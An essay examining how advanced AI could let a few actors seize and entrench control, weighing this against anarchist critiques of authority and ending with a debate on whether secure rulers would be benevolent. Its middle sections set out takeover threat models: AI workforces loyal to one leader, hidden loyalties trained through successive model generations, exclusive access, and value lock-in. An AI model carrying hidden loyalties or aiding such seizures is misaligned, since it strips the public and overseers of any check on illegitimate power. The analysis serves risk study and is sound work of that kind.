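# Control of the future by a few powerful actors, and the anarchist critique of technological governance

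## The question, the present distribution of power, and the main terms

Control by a few means that a small number of people make the important decisions for everyone and nobody else can overrule or remove them. Philosophers have argued over milder versions of it since antiquity. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and Aristotle sorted constitutions by whether one person, a few or the many governed. The argument has returned because of advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most work that people do, including AI research. Rulers have always needed many people to do their work, but whoever directs such systems might need hardly any. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, ranks this prospect among the world's most pressing problems in its guide *Extreme power concentration*, but concedes high uncertainty about its scope and about what would help.

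Anarchism is an older family of views that bears on the same question. Anarchists reject the state's claim to authority and place the burden of proof on every hierarchy. They have objected to government by officials and by experts, and some also object to large technical systems because, they argue, nobody can run a railway or a power grid without a chain of command. If anarchists are right, a future in which a few people control the decisive technologies would be an extreme case of something already wrong with the present. Otherwise, some concentration of control may be tolerable or even necessary, and the dispute is over how much.

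### What "controlled by a few" means

Control is tighter when fewer people decide, when they decide more of life, and when they are harder to remove. These three factors can vary independently. Twelve jurors can settle whether a defendant is guilty, but they hear one case and are then dismissed. The nine justices of the United States Supreme Court are few and very hard to remove, but they rule only on disputes that somebody brings to them. An absolute monarch of the seventeenth century held office for life and claimed authority over nearly everything, but with few officials and bad roads, he had little control over what happened in a distant village.

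The number of deciders is less simple than it looks. A dictator may sign the orders alone, but soldiers, clerks and engineers have to carry them out, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. A count of signatures therefore understates how many people hold a partial veto. (Much of the worry about AI is that it could do these people's jobs, and the veto would go with the job.)

80,000 Hours counts a small group as controlling the future only if it makes all of the important decisions about it. No institution does so now, not even the most powerful government, so the guide treats the seizure of a single government as a possible step towards that outcome, with perhaps a long way still to go. Such control may be easier to achieve than it sounds, though, because control over one thing can spread to others. Someone who owns the only well in a desert town formally controls only the water. But the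 owner can attach conditions to the water, about rents or votes or whom one marries, and the townspeople will have to take them seriously. Here, a technology is decisive when controlling it gives someone similar power over other people's decisions.

Rulers have lost office to voters, courts, rival factions, foreign armies and old age. Lock-in is the entrenchment of rulers or values so firmly that later generations cannot change them, and it would require preventing all of these forms of removal. People can also keep the formal right to remove rulers after losing the practical ability to do so. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that elections continue but the world changes so fast between them that the results have little influence.

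None of the three has a natural threshold, so reasonable people will draw the line in different places. Nine people or five thousand families could hold the world "tightly". The extreme is clearer. Very few people would decide nearly everything, and there would be no way to remove them.

### Power, political authority and legitimacy

Suppose you are driving home and have to stop because a lorry has broken down across the road. The lorry's driver has affected what you can do. Power is the capacity to do this or to get things done, whether or not anyone accepts it as rightful. The next evening, a police officer stands at the same spot and holds up a hand. Unlike the lorry driver, she claims that you ought to stop because she has told you to. This is political authority, a claimed right to give commands that others have a duty to obey because the commands were given. If a child is crossing,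 you have a duty to stop even without an officer there, so the child's safety does not show that you have a duty to obey the officer because she commands it.

Whether her claim is valid depends on legitimacy, which a ruler or institution has when it is morally entitled to rule. She could stop the car just as effectively if she were an impostor in a hired uniform, or a real officer of an army that invaded last month. Sociologists often use "legitimacy" to mean that people believe their rulers are entitled to rule. People can sincerely believe this when it is false, for example if they have heard nothing except praise of their government.

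The distinction between power and authority matters because writers on AI mostly fear power, while anarchists mostly attack authority. A company with an enormous workforce of AI systems could shape everyone's life without claiming that anyone had a duty to obey it. The anarchист arguments apply to a weak and kindly state as much as to a strong one. We can't infer whether a group has a right to rule from the fact that it has too much power, or how dangerous a particular state is from an argument that no state has such a right.

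### The present as a baseline

Any claim that the future would be worse depends on a comparison with the present, which is poorer and less free than many readers of such claims will assume.

According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, after adjustment for local prices. That rate has not changed since 2019. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank describes most of them as one shock away from falling back into poverty.

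Most people also have no effective vote. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, puts 74 percent of the world's population, six billion people, in autocracies at the end of 2025. It counts a country as an electoral democracy when elections are free, fair and recurring, everyone can vote, parties can form and compete, and the people elected hold power. The other 26 percent live in countries that meet this standard, including 7 percent in liberal democracies, which also have working checks on the executive and a strong rule of law. Of the world's population, 46 percent live in electoral autocracies, such as India and Pakistan, which hold elections that fall short of the standard, and 28 percent live in closed autocracies, such as China.

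These classifications rest on expert judgement, and some are close calls. Nord and colleagues identify 21 countries, including Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Kenya, that measurement error could have put on the wrong side of the line between democracy and autocracy. India's classification affects the trend most. Our World in Data, using the same classification, reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and 1.4 billion of those who lost them are Indians. If India still counted as a democracy, the 2025 figure would be about 3.6 billion and the decline much smaller. Even then, more than half of humanity would live under rulers it cannot vote out in a fair election.

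Power is more spread out among countries and companies. As evidence, 80,000 Hours says that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as one percent. The figure for countries is now slightly out of date. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart based on the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, puts the United States at $32.64 trillion out of just over $128 trillion, or about 25.5 percent, at market exchange rates. After correcting for lower prices in poorer countries, China comes first, with 19.6 percent of world output in 2025 against 14.6 percent for the United States, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). No country comes close to half on either measure. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a government can buy abroad, including chips, and the corrected figures to what it can do with labour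 and materials at home.

Production of the strongest AI models is far more concentrated than output in general. A handful of companies build them, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with competition from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The IMF's October outlook, as reported in the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026), traced over three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI hardware to the United States and China, though that figure doesn't show how the equipment is divided among firms. Outsiders also see only part of what the firms have, since companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, as 80,000 Hours points out. These companies already look like control by a few in the number of deciders, but not in their reach or in how hard they would be to remove. They make few of the decisions that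 govern most people's lives, they compete with one another, and they answer to governments that can pass laws against them.

How much people would lose under the permanent rule of a small group depends on how they are governed now. Denmark has one of the highest scores in the V-Dem data and Eritrea one of the lowest. A Dane would lose a vote, a free press and courts that can stop the government. An Eritrean has none of these to lose, and might gain a great deal if the new rulers were richer or milder than the old. But people can flee today's autocracies, foreign journalists report on them, neighbouring states put pressure on them, and their rulers die. Control of the whole world by a few would leave nowhere to flee to, which would be a loss even for the people who are worst governed now.

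### Worse than today, or worse than the alternatives?

People who ask whether such a future would be bad often confuse whether it would be worse than the present with whether it would be worse than the other futures we could have had. Poverty figures show how much the answers can differ. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. This is an enormous success compared with 1990, but it falls seriously short of what could have happened. The bank calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling at its 2000 to 2013 pace.

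Rule by a few could be better than the present and still worse than an available alternative. Suppose a small group used advanced AI to end extreme poverty and then kept all political decisions to itself permanently. In material terms, the world would be better than today's, but it would be worse than one that ended poverty with the same machines and let people keep, or gain, a vote. Defending the group by pointing to the poverty of 2026 may therefore miss its critics' objection, since they may be comparing its rule with that alternative. Conversely, if the realistic alternative were a catastrophe that killed most people, permanent rule by a few might be worse than today and still be the best available option. Among the arguments against working on the problem, 80,000 Hours lists both that the future might be all right even under concentrated power and that concentration could reduce other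 risks from AI. The first argument does not by itself address the alternatives, as the second does, because a future can be all right and still be much worse than it had to be.

We also can't assume that present conditions will continue by default. Mahler (2026) found in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, and the World Bank expects more extreme poverty in 2030 than now unless economic growth per person picks up. Nord and colleagues estimate that 41 percent of people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic and 5 percent in countries that are becoming more democratic. A future without tight control by a few actors might be much worse than the present in these respects, or advanced AI might make it much better.

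Comparing a possible future with today has the advantage that we can measure present conditions. But the comparison that should guide choices is with the alternatives, and it depends on guesses about which futures are available and how likely each is. Much of the disagreement about concentrated control is between people who want similar things but make different guesses.

### Five measures

"Worse" also needs more than one scale. Material welfare is the easiest to state: whether people have enough to eat, a home, medicine and some margin against bad luck. Physical security is safety from violence, whether it comes from criminals, foreign armies, the government's own police or a weapon that kills millions. It is a serious concern today. Nord and colleagues found that freedom from torture was substantially worse in 33 countries than it had been ten years earlier.

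People mean different things by freedom. On one view, you are free as long as nobody interferes with you. On another, you are unfree whenever somebody could interfere at will and with impunity, even if they never do. Philosophers call this domination. A mild dictator's subjects may be free in the first sense but not the second. Political equality concerns people's standing in collective decisions, particularly whether each person's voice counts about equally. People can have a great deal of private freedom without political equality, as in a colony whose governor leaves them alone.

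The fifth measure is a society's ability to correct mistakes, which means finding out that a decision was bad and then reversing it. This requires a press that reports failures, officials who dare to pass on bad news, and some way of replacing the people responsible. It differs from the other four measures because it affects how they will develop. For example, a ruler who builds the wrong flood defences will repeat the mistake if nobody can object. Even if people under some regime are well fed this year, we can't say much about whether their grandchildren will be unless we also know what happens when the government gets something wrong.

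The measures can conflict. A capable autocracy might do well on welfare and security but badly on political equality, so its ranking depends on how much weight each measure is given. Few people would ignore any of the five measures or let one override all the others.

### The strands of anarchism

In everyday speech "anarchy" means disorder, but the Greek word it comes from means being without a ruler. The French writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who in 1840 became the first person to call himself an anarchist approvingly, held that society finds its order in the absence of masters. Most anarchists since have objected to rulers but agreed that people need rules and organisation, and have proposed federations, cooperatives, assemblies, contracts and arbitration to provide them. Critics predict that a society without rulers would fall into disorder anyway, and they may be right, but anarchists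 deny it.

Beyond that, anarchists disagree widely. Philosophical anarchism is only the thesis that no existing state has legitimate authority. A philosophical anarchist may pay taxes, obey most laws (for instance because they forbid things that are wrong anyway), and have no wish to abolish the state. Social anarchists, such as Mikhail Bakunin and Peter Kropotkin, want to abolish both the state and capitalism, because they regard an owner's command over workers as the same kind of wrong as an official's command over citizens. They would put workplaces and land under the control of the people who use them. Market anarchists, such as Murray Rothbard, also want to abolish the state but would keep private property and have competing firms sell protection and settle disputes. To social anarchists, this looks like handing power to the richest people. Green anarchists also object to industry and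 to the human domination of nature. Some want small-scale, ecological technology under local control, and the most radical would give up industrial civilisation and even farming.

Because of these differences, anarchists would judge a future run by a few people with advanced AI differently. A market anarchist might accept a very rich AI company if it got its wealth by trade and forced nobody, while a social anarchist would consider the company effectively a ruler. A radical green anarchist would object to the machines no matter who owned them. But all of them reject the present as a standard of acceptable government, so they would not accept a future for being no worse than today's states, since it would still share those states' faults.

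## How advanced AI could make rule by a few secure and lasting

Rulers have depended on other people's cooperation even when nobody accepted their authority. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and argued that he would fall if his subjects stopped serving him. Farmers, soldiers and officials could also limit a ruler's power without rebelling, by hiding grain, deserting or deliberately losing paperwork.

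Rulers have had selfish reasons to look after at least some of their subjects. As 80,000 Hours notes, healthier and happier people do more productive work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho traces the modern welfare state to fear of revolt. The industrial revolution drove rural workers into city slums, socialists threatened revolution, and Western governments responded with pensions, public schools and health care. Carvalho thinks advanced AI and humanoid robots could end the mutual dependence between rulers and subjects, because a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to deserve attention.

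### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory makes the link between dependence and good treatment more exact. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) use two numbers to describe a political system. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. W may be around half the voters in a democracy and a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards for their supporters. The larger W is, the more leaders emphasise effective public policy.

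Suppose a ruler of 1,000 people has 100 units to spend and needs W supporters. He can divide the money among them, giving each 100/W, or spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 5 units to every person in the country. The supporters prefer cash when W is below 20, because each of them then gets more than 5 units. With 50 supporters, cash would give each only 2, so the ruler provides the water, and the other 950 people benefit too. With ten supporters, cash gives each 10, so he pays them instead, although the water would have been worth 5,000 units in total and the cash is worth 100.

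The ruler may not have to hand over the whole budget. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, explains that a leader has to pay the coalition just enough that its members would not do better by defecting to a rival. If their best alternative is the water, the ruler can match its value to ten supporters with 50 units and keep the other 50. With two supporters he keeps 90. Supporters who defect also risk being replaced. If a successful rival picked ten supporters at random from all 1,000 people, someone who had helped him into office would have a 1 percent chance of being among them. A ruler can therefore buy loyalty cheaply when the pool of potential supporters (S) is large and the coalition he needs (W) is small.

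If W falls from 50 to 10 because AI takes over the jobs of most of the officers, police and tax officials the ruler relied on, the waterworks no longer help him stay in power, even though his character and the price of water have not changed. If W falls to zero, he can keep all 100 units and still be safe, so he would give to other people only out of charity. AI might also push the other way by making public goods cheaper. If the same 100 units bought a good worth 20 to everyone, giving supporters cash would serve him better only when W was below 5, so a ruler with ten supporters would provide the good. But W could still fall below this lower threshold.

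Political scientists dispute how closely real governments follow this arithmetic. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that Tanzanian districts with smaller winning coalitions got more private goods such as maize vouchers, while those with larger coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. They counted road construction as a private good, so the line between private and public goods is not obvious. Critics have challenged the statistics in some other tests of the theory, and its originators accepted one of the criticisms but still hold that coalition size predicts what governments provide. Nobody has observed a modern state with W near zero, so applying the theory to advanced AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

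Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that leaders who face a threat of revolution can appease people with more public goods or restrict the ones that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly, and that the choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' wages loses revenue if it stops them from meeting and talking, while one that relies on taxing a few AI companies might lose very little.

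### Seizing institutions

According to 80,000 Hours, a few people could gain control by seizing existing institutions, becoming rich enough to bypass them, or interfering with others' ability to understand what is happening. The experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most. It is especially worried about combinations of these routes, since money buys influence over information and it is easier to take power from people who are confused.

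Small groups have seized governments without any AI, though almost never in mature democracies. The profile mentions a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. Such coups work when the rest of the army stands aside, perhaps because officers fear bloodshed, don't know what is happening, or believe the plotters have already won. Even a tiny coup has therefore depended on thousands of other people choosing not to intervene.

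In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, ask what would happen if plotters no longer needed those people. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The most likely plotters, in their view, are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects. They describe three developments that could make a coup possible.

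One way this could happen is through an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, and has developers train them to follow his personal orders instead of the law. Each replacement can pass for ordinary modernisation. When he later cancels an election, the people who might have refused to help him no longer work for the government.

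AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, described how the head of an AI company could instruct its systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation, which would do the same to the generation after it. The company would sell its models to the government and the armed forces, and he could then tell them to take over. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, according to the 80,000 Hours profile, though so far these are basic and easy to detect. The plan is most dangerous when one company is far ahead, and it would be much harder to carry out if outsiders could test the company's models with tools about as good as its own.

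The remaining danger is exclusive access. Senior people in an AI project or a government reserve the strongest systems for themselves, use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else, and gain power step by step until they can stage a coup. This doesn't require hidden loyalty, and there can be legitimate reasons for restricting access, such as keeping weapons knowledge away from terrorists.

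### Becoming too rich to need permission

Workers earn around half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year by the estimate in the 80,000 Hours profile. If AI did most of their work, much of that money could go to whoever owned the AI. Governments might then depend on a handful of companies for most of their revenue, which would make those companies hard to refuse.

A country or company could go further and outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with half of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else grew by 3 percent, it would have 99 percent after about twenty years, without invading anyone. But 80,000 Hours thinks it would have to start with more than half of output, forgo some of the gains from trade, and keep its technology from leaking throughout. No country is near half of world output now. 80,000 Hours also suggests that the leader in AI could claim resources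 in space before anyone else can get there, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether such claims would be defensible.

Most people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could take the economy, culture and the state out of human control. These systems have served people in part because they needed people to run them. A firm that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to follow. As wages fall, workers spend less and pay less tax, so firms and governments have less reason to care what they want. AI also takes over more of the work of running government and producing news and entertainment, which used to give the people who did it some influence. Each loss makes the next one harder to resist, because people with little money and little influence struggle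 to obtain laws that would protect them. The paper concludes that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of the economic part of the scenario. AI becomes capable, businesses adopt it widely, people lose the jobs they could live on, and eventually they cannot afford basic necessities. One objection is that people would act long before the last step. Mass unemployment might lead to riots, a financial crisis or a ban on the machines, any of which could halt the progress that was causing it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is serious if the process is slow and visible, but weaker if states keep people comfortable on handouts, because they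 might not notice until later that they have lost their leverage.

Gradual disempowerment would produce control by a few if most people lost their influence while a few owners or officials still directed the AI systems. If it went far enough, those few would lose control too, and AI systems would make the decisions.

### Interfering with public understanding

Almost everyone would lose from control by a few, so people have strong reasons to prevent it if they can see it coming. 80,000 Hours suggests several reasons they might not. Companies and governments can keep their strongest systems secret. Change may be so fast that only those with the best AI can follow it. People who ask an AI system for political advice may get answers that favour the company that built it, even if nobody intended this. A group with far more computing power could run a separate lobbying campaign for every member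 of a legislature.

The profile illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI. When a president proposes blocking its merger with a rival, economic models predict collapse if he does, and voters' own AI advisers tell them the merger is in the national interest. The models and the advisers all come from the merging companies. In the interview, Hadshar imagined elections continuing in such a world, with biased AI systems helping parties choose their candidates and the candidates competing over who offers the best handouts.

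80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough alone. It matters mainly because it could disable the defences against the other two. A public that understood what was happening could vote, sue or strike while those things still worked.

### Subordinates who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament. Officers in the elite units balked, and the coup collapsed within three days. Human subordinates can always refuse orders. Most obey most of the time, and those who refuse may be killed, but a plotter can never be sure who will refuse, which can deter him from trying.

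A developer can train AI to obey. Copies of a model have the same dispositions, so a million copies are more like one subordinate than a million separate people. A ruler who has one willing copy doesn't need to persuade the rest.

This applies equally to a model trained to refuse. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the help of many people, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. The company wants Claude to refuse such help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even when Anthropic itself asks for it. It asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts, elections and a free press, and acts openly. It also lists assisting an attempt to seize extreme and illegitimate control among the few things Claude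 must never do.

How much protection this gives depends on the people who train the model. Anthropic could write a different constitution for the next version of Claude. It also asks Claude not to undermine the company's ability to correct or retrain it, so Claude can refuse to do the work itself but should not resist being replaced by a model that would do it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

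A 2026 dispute over a narrower kind of refusal showed how one government reacted to a supplier's limits. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses", according to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. This barred military contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

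Anthropic challenged the designations separately, and the courts split. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, recounts that a federal court in California ruled in August that one was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements about AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform authorised work. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law concerns a company's actions, whatever its motives. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version after delivery. The court relied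 on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that the company had since resolved.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's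 Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department was asking for lawful uses, not help with a coup, but the case still bears on the refusal argument. When one supplier refuses, a government can look for another, so a refusal is a lasting obstacle only if the other capable suppliers refuse too. By June the department was already testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

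The government also has reason to worry, because a company that can decide which orders an army's systems will carry out has power over an elected government that no voter gave it. A few executives held the veto in this case, whereas thousands of people share it when conscripts refuse orders. Someone who fears control by a few has reason to be uneasy about both the government and the company.

### Why such rule might last

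In his essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered what could make a dictatorship last. He argued that totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, have been most vulnerable during succession. After Stalin and Mao died, less committed men took over and relaxed the system. Freer and richer countries also undermined these regimes, because their people and officials could see that life was better elsewhere. Caplan therefore feared a world government most, since its people would have no other country to compare it with. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand.

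Advanced AI could protect a regime from old age, revolt and foreign rivals. Human dictators die, but 80,000 Hours notes that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death. With all economic and military work automated, a general strike would stop nothing, and an uprising would face an army with no soldiers who could defect. If one power ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could defeat it or shelter its exiles. 80,000 Hours adds that even the survival of several powers might not prevent lasting rule, if AI let states make permanently binding commitments and one of them used threats to extort recognition of its regime for ever.

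*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could keep an institution to its founders' aims. Institutions drift from those aims because new people join, memories fade and later generations reinterpret the rules. An institution staffed by AI could avoid much of this by storing its values as digital information, including in AI systems able to interpret them, and keeping many copies in different places. It could compare the copies to find and repair errors, and consult an unaltered copy of the original system when a new situation raised doubts about what the founders meant. The paper concludes that such an institution could probably pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, provided that nothing outside it was strong enough to intervene.

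That is a claim about what would be possible. A group of rulers would first have to agree on what to lock in, and they might instead keep their options open or fall out with one another. They would also have to get AI to hold exactly the values they intended, because any early mistake would be locked in too. Even so, a lock-in far shorter than a million years would matter, since one lasting three centuries would cover about ten generations.

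### Why power might stay dispersed

Whether one developer could gain a runaway lead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If each generation of models doubled the speed of research, ten generations would make it about a thousand times faster. If the first generation doubled it but each later gain were half the one before (50 percent, then 25, and so on), the total speed-up would stay below fivefold, and rivals a year behind would have time to catch up. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence. Developers have automated much more of their own work since then, so that estimate may be out of date.

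Competition could spread the benefits as well. If several companies sell models of similar quality, customers don't depend on any one of them, and open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, would weaken the sellers further. Carvalho thought that the release of the cheap and capable DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 had made this outcome much more likely. But he argues that although cheap AI would reduce the market power of AI companies, workers would still lose their bargaining power to whoever owned the machines. Even if competition protects the public from any single owner, the owners as a group may need nothing that the public can offer.

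People who hold power now would also resist. Politicians, generals, billionaires, voters and the press all stand to lose if one small group takes over, and in democracies they have laws and courts to use against it. This is probably the best reason for optimism, but they would have to notice in time and act together, and some may prefer to join the likely winner.

A democracy can survive wealth that does not depend on workers. A commenter on the online essay *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* pointed to Norway, which was already a rich democracy when it found oil and did not become noticeably more authoritarian. He conceded that this is a single case, and that oil provides far less than the 95 percent of national income he imagined coming from AI. Norway also still needed its people as teachers, soldiers and taxpayers.

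Finally, a would-be ruler has to trust the AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who doubt that AI will reliably pursue the goals they give it may hesitate to use it in a coup, because it could turn on them. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters who have replaced their human helpers with AI can't easily use humans to keep it in check. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control of the AI, leaving everyone else worse off than if the coup had worked.

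## Whether secure rulers would treat their subjects well

A ruler who needs no supporters can still be kind. In selectorate theory, he can choose freely whether to keep the whole budget or spend it on public goods such as clean water. If advanced AI meant that a ruler no longer needed other people, his subjects' welfare would therefore depend on what he wanted when nobody could stop him, and on how his wants changed over the years.

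Most people who think about this expect the worst. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety on the online forum LessWrong, is guardedly optimistic, and in 2026 he debated the question there with a user who goes by cousin_it. The two had already disagreed in comment threads and chose an unusual procedure. Each wrote a statement and sent it to the other in private. Each then strengthened his own text against the other's and sent it again. They kept this up for about ten rounds over roughly a month, until both agreed to stop, and published the final pair of statements while still disagreeing. Herd's outgrew the planned length, so he put the whole argument in a separate essay, Herd (2026), *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.)

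Herd claims that most people wish others more good than ill. He thinks rulers have been cruel mainly because they were greedy or badly informed, and because they had to fight for power and feared losing it. In his view, someone in secure control of an obedient superintelligence would have an honest adviser and no rivals to fear, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost. Over decades or centuries of safe reflection, the ruler's values would become more coherent and, if he was already a decent person, better. Herd sums this up by saying that secure power "purifies". If one powerful person gains and keeps such control, he puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the chance of a horrible one at 1 to 10 percent.

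Neither man wants this future. Both would prefer that nobody build such systems yet, or that the systems follow human morality rather than one person's orders. Herd leans towards concentrated control only because he fears wide access to superintelligence more. That argument is separate from the two men's disagreement about what a secure ruler would do.

### Goodwill towards strangers

Herd counts people as basically good if their wish to see others do well outweighs their wish to see them suffer. This standard is low enough that a ruler who cares only a little about strangers meets it, provided any wish to see them suffer is weaker still. Herd believes that nearly everyone meets it, including most people diagnosed with psychopathy, and guesses that the truly sadistic make up less than 1 percent of humanity. He treats the desire for dominance as a separate trait, so a domineering person can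 still count as good.

Economists use the dictator game to test how people treat strangers who have no power over them. One participant receives some money and decides how much of it, if any, to give to an anonymous second person. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. The dictators gave away about 28 percent on average, although over a third gave nothing. This fits Herd's claim fairly well, since his claim requires only a small amount of goodwill.

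But how many dictators give depends on their options. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, allowed some dictators to take money from the other person as well as give it. About 70 percent gave something in the ordinary game, but only about 10 percent did when they could take up to five dollars. Some of the apparent generosity probably came from not wanting to look as selfish as the game allowed. An all-powerful ruler can always take, so the second version is closer to his position.

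A commenter on Herd's essay objected that Herd had described ordinary evil and then excused it. The commenter argued that few wicked people hurt others when they would lose a lot by it. They do it for a small profit or a moment's pleasure, and a tyrant with such a motive isn't just a good man in bad circumstances. Herd replied that profit would no longer motivate somebody whose machines could outproduce everyone else. This doesn't address pleasure, since sexual exploitation and humiliation require other people however rich the ruler is.

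In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he calls rough, Davidson (2025) argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards. He thinks it plausible that future AI systems would, on average, meet those standards better than a randomly selected human. The eventual ruler would not be randomly selected, however. Herd accepts that callous people are overrepresented in high positions, and says he would not call the gamble safe even if he is right about the average person.

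### Fear, greed and the size of the gap

Eisner's *Killing Kings* (2011) found that about 15 percent of 1,513 European monarchs between the years 600 and 1800 were murdered. Herd adds that a king who lost power often risked torture for himself and his family. A ruler who fears this may kill a rival, or a rival's children, even if he takes no pleasure in killing.

Cousin_it's main counterexample is Leopold II, who as king of the Belgians shared power with an elected parliament and reigned over a fairly free and prosperous country. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. His agents there took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands to enforce rubber quotas, and the death toll probably ran into the millions, although nobody had counted the population beforehand. Since the same man ruled both places, cousin_it concludes that abuse depends mostly on how much power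 the ruler has over his subjects.

Herd's answer is that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with a superintelligence could have all the goods he liked without forcing anyone to work. He reads late Russian serfdom in the same way. Nobles squeezed their serfs for money, most harshly when they faced ruin themselves, but were rarely cruel for its own sake. (Herd says that he learned everything he knows about the period by asking AI models, so this example carries little weight.)

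The comparison between Belgium and the Congo holds Leopold's character constant, which is rare in history, but other things changed along with his power. He never visited the Congo, he and his agents regarded its people as inferior, and the profits depended on their labour. The case does count against explaining cruelty by fear alone, because the Congolese were no threat to Leopold in Brussels. Greed explains more. Although he was already a king, his wants had grown with his means, and he spent much of the rubber money on grand buildings.

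Cousin_it also asks what happens to people whom the powerful don't need. The early United States had little use for Native Americans as workers, and this did not protect them. Herd replies that the settlers wanted their land. That is true, but it shows that people who are useless to a ruler are still in danger if they occupy something he wants. A ruler with access to the resources of space would have less reason to take any particular piece of land, though he might still want it because he liked it.

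### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tried to find out whether power itself makes people worse. The best-known attempt, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is weak evidence. Student volunteers played guards and prisoners, and the guards turned abusive within days, but the historian Thibault Le Texier later showed from the archives that the organisers had coached them. In a similar study that Reicher and Haslam ran for the BBC and published in 2006, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

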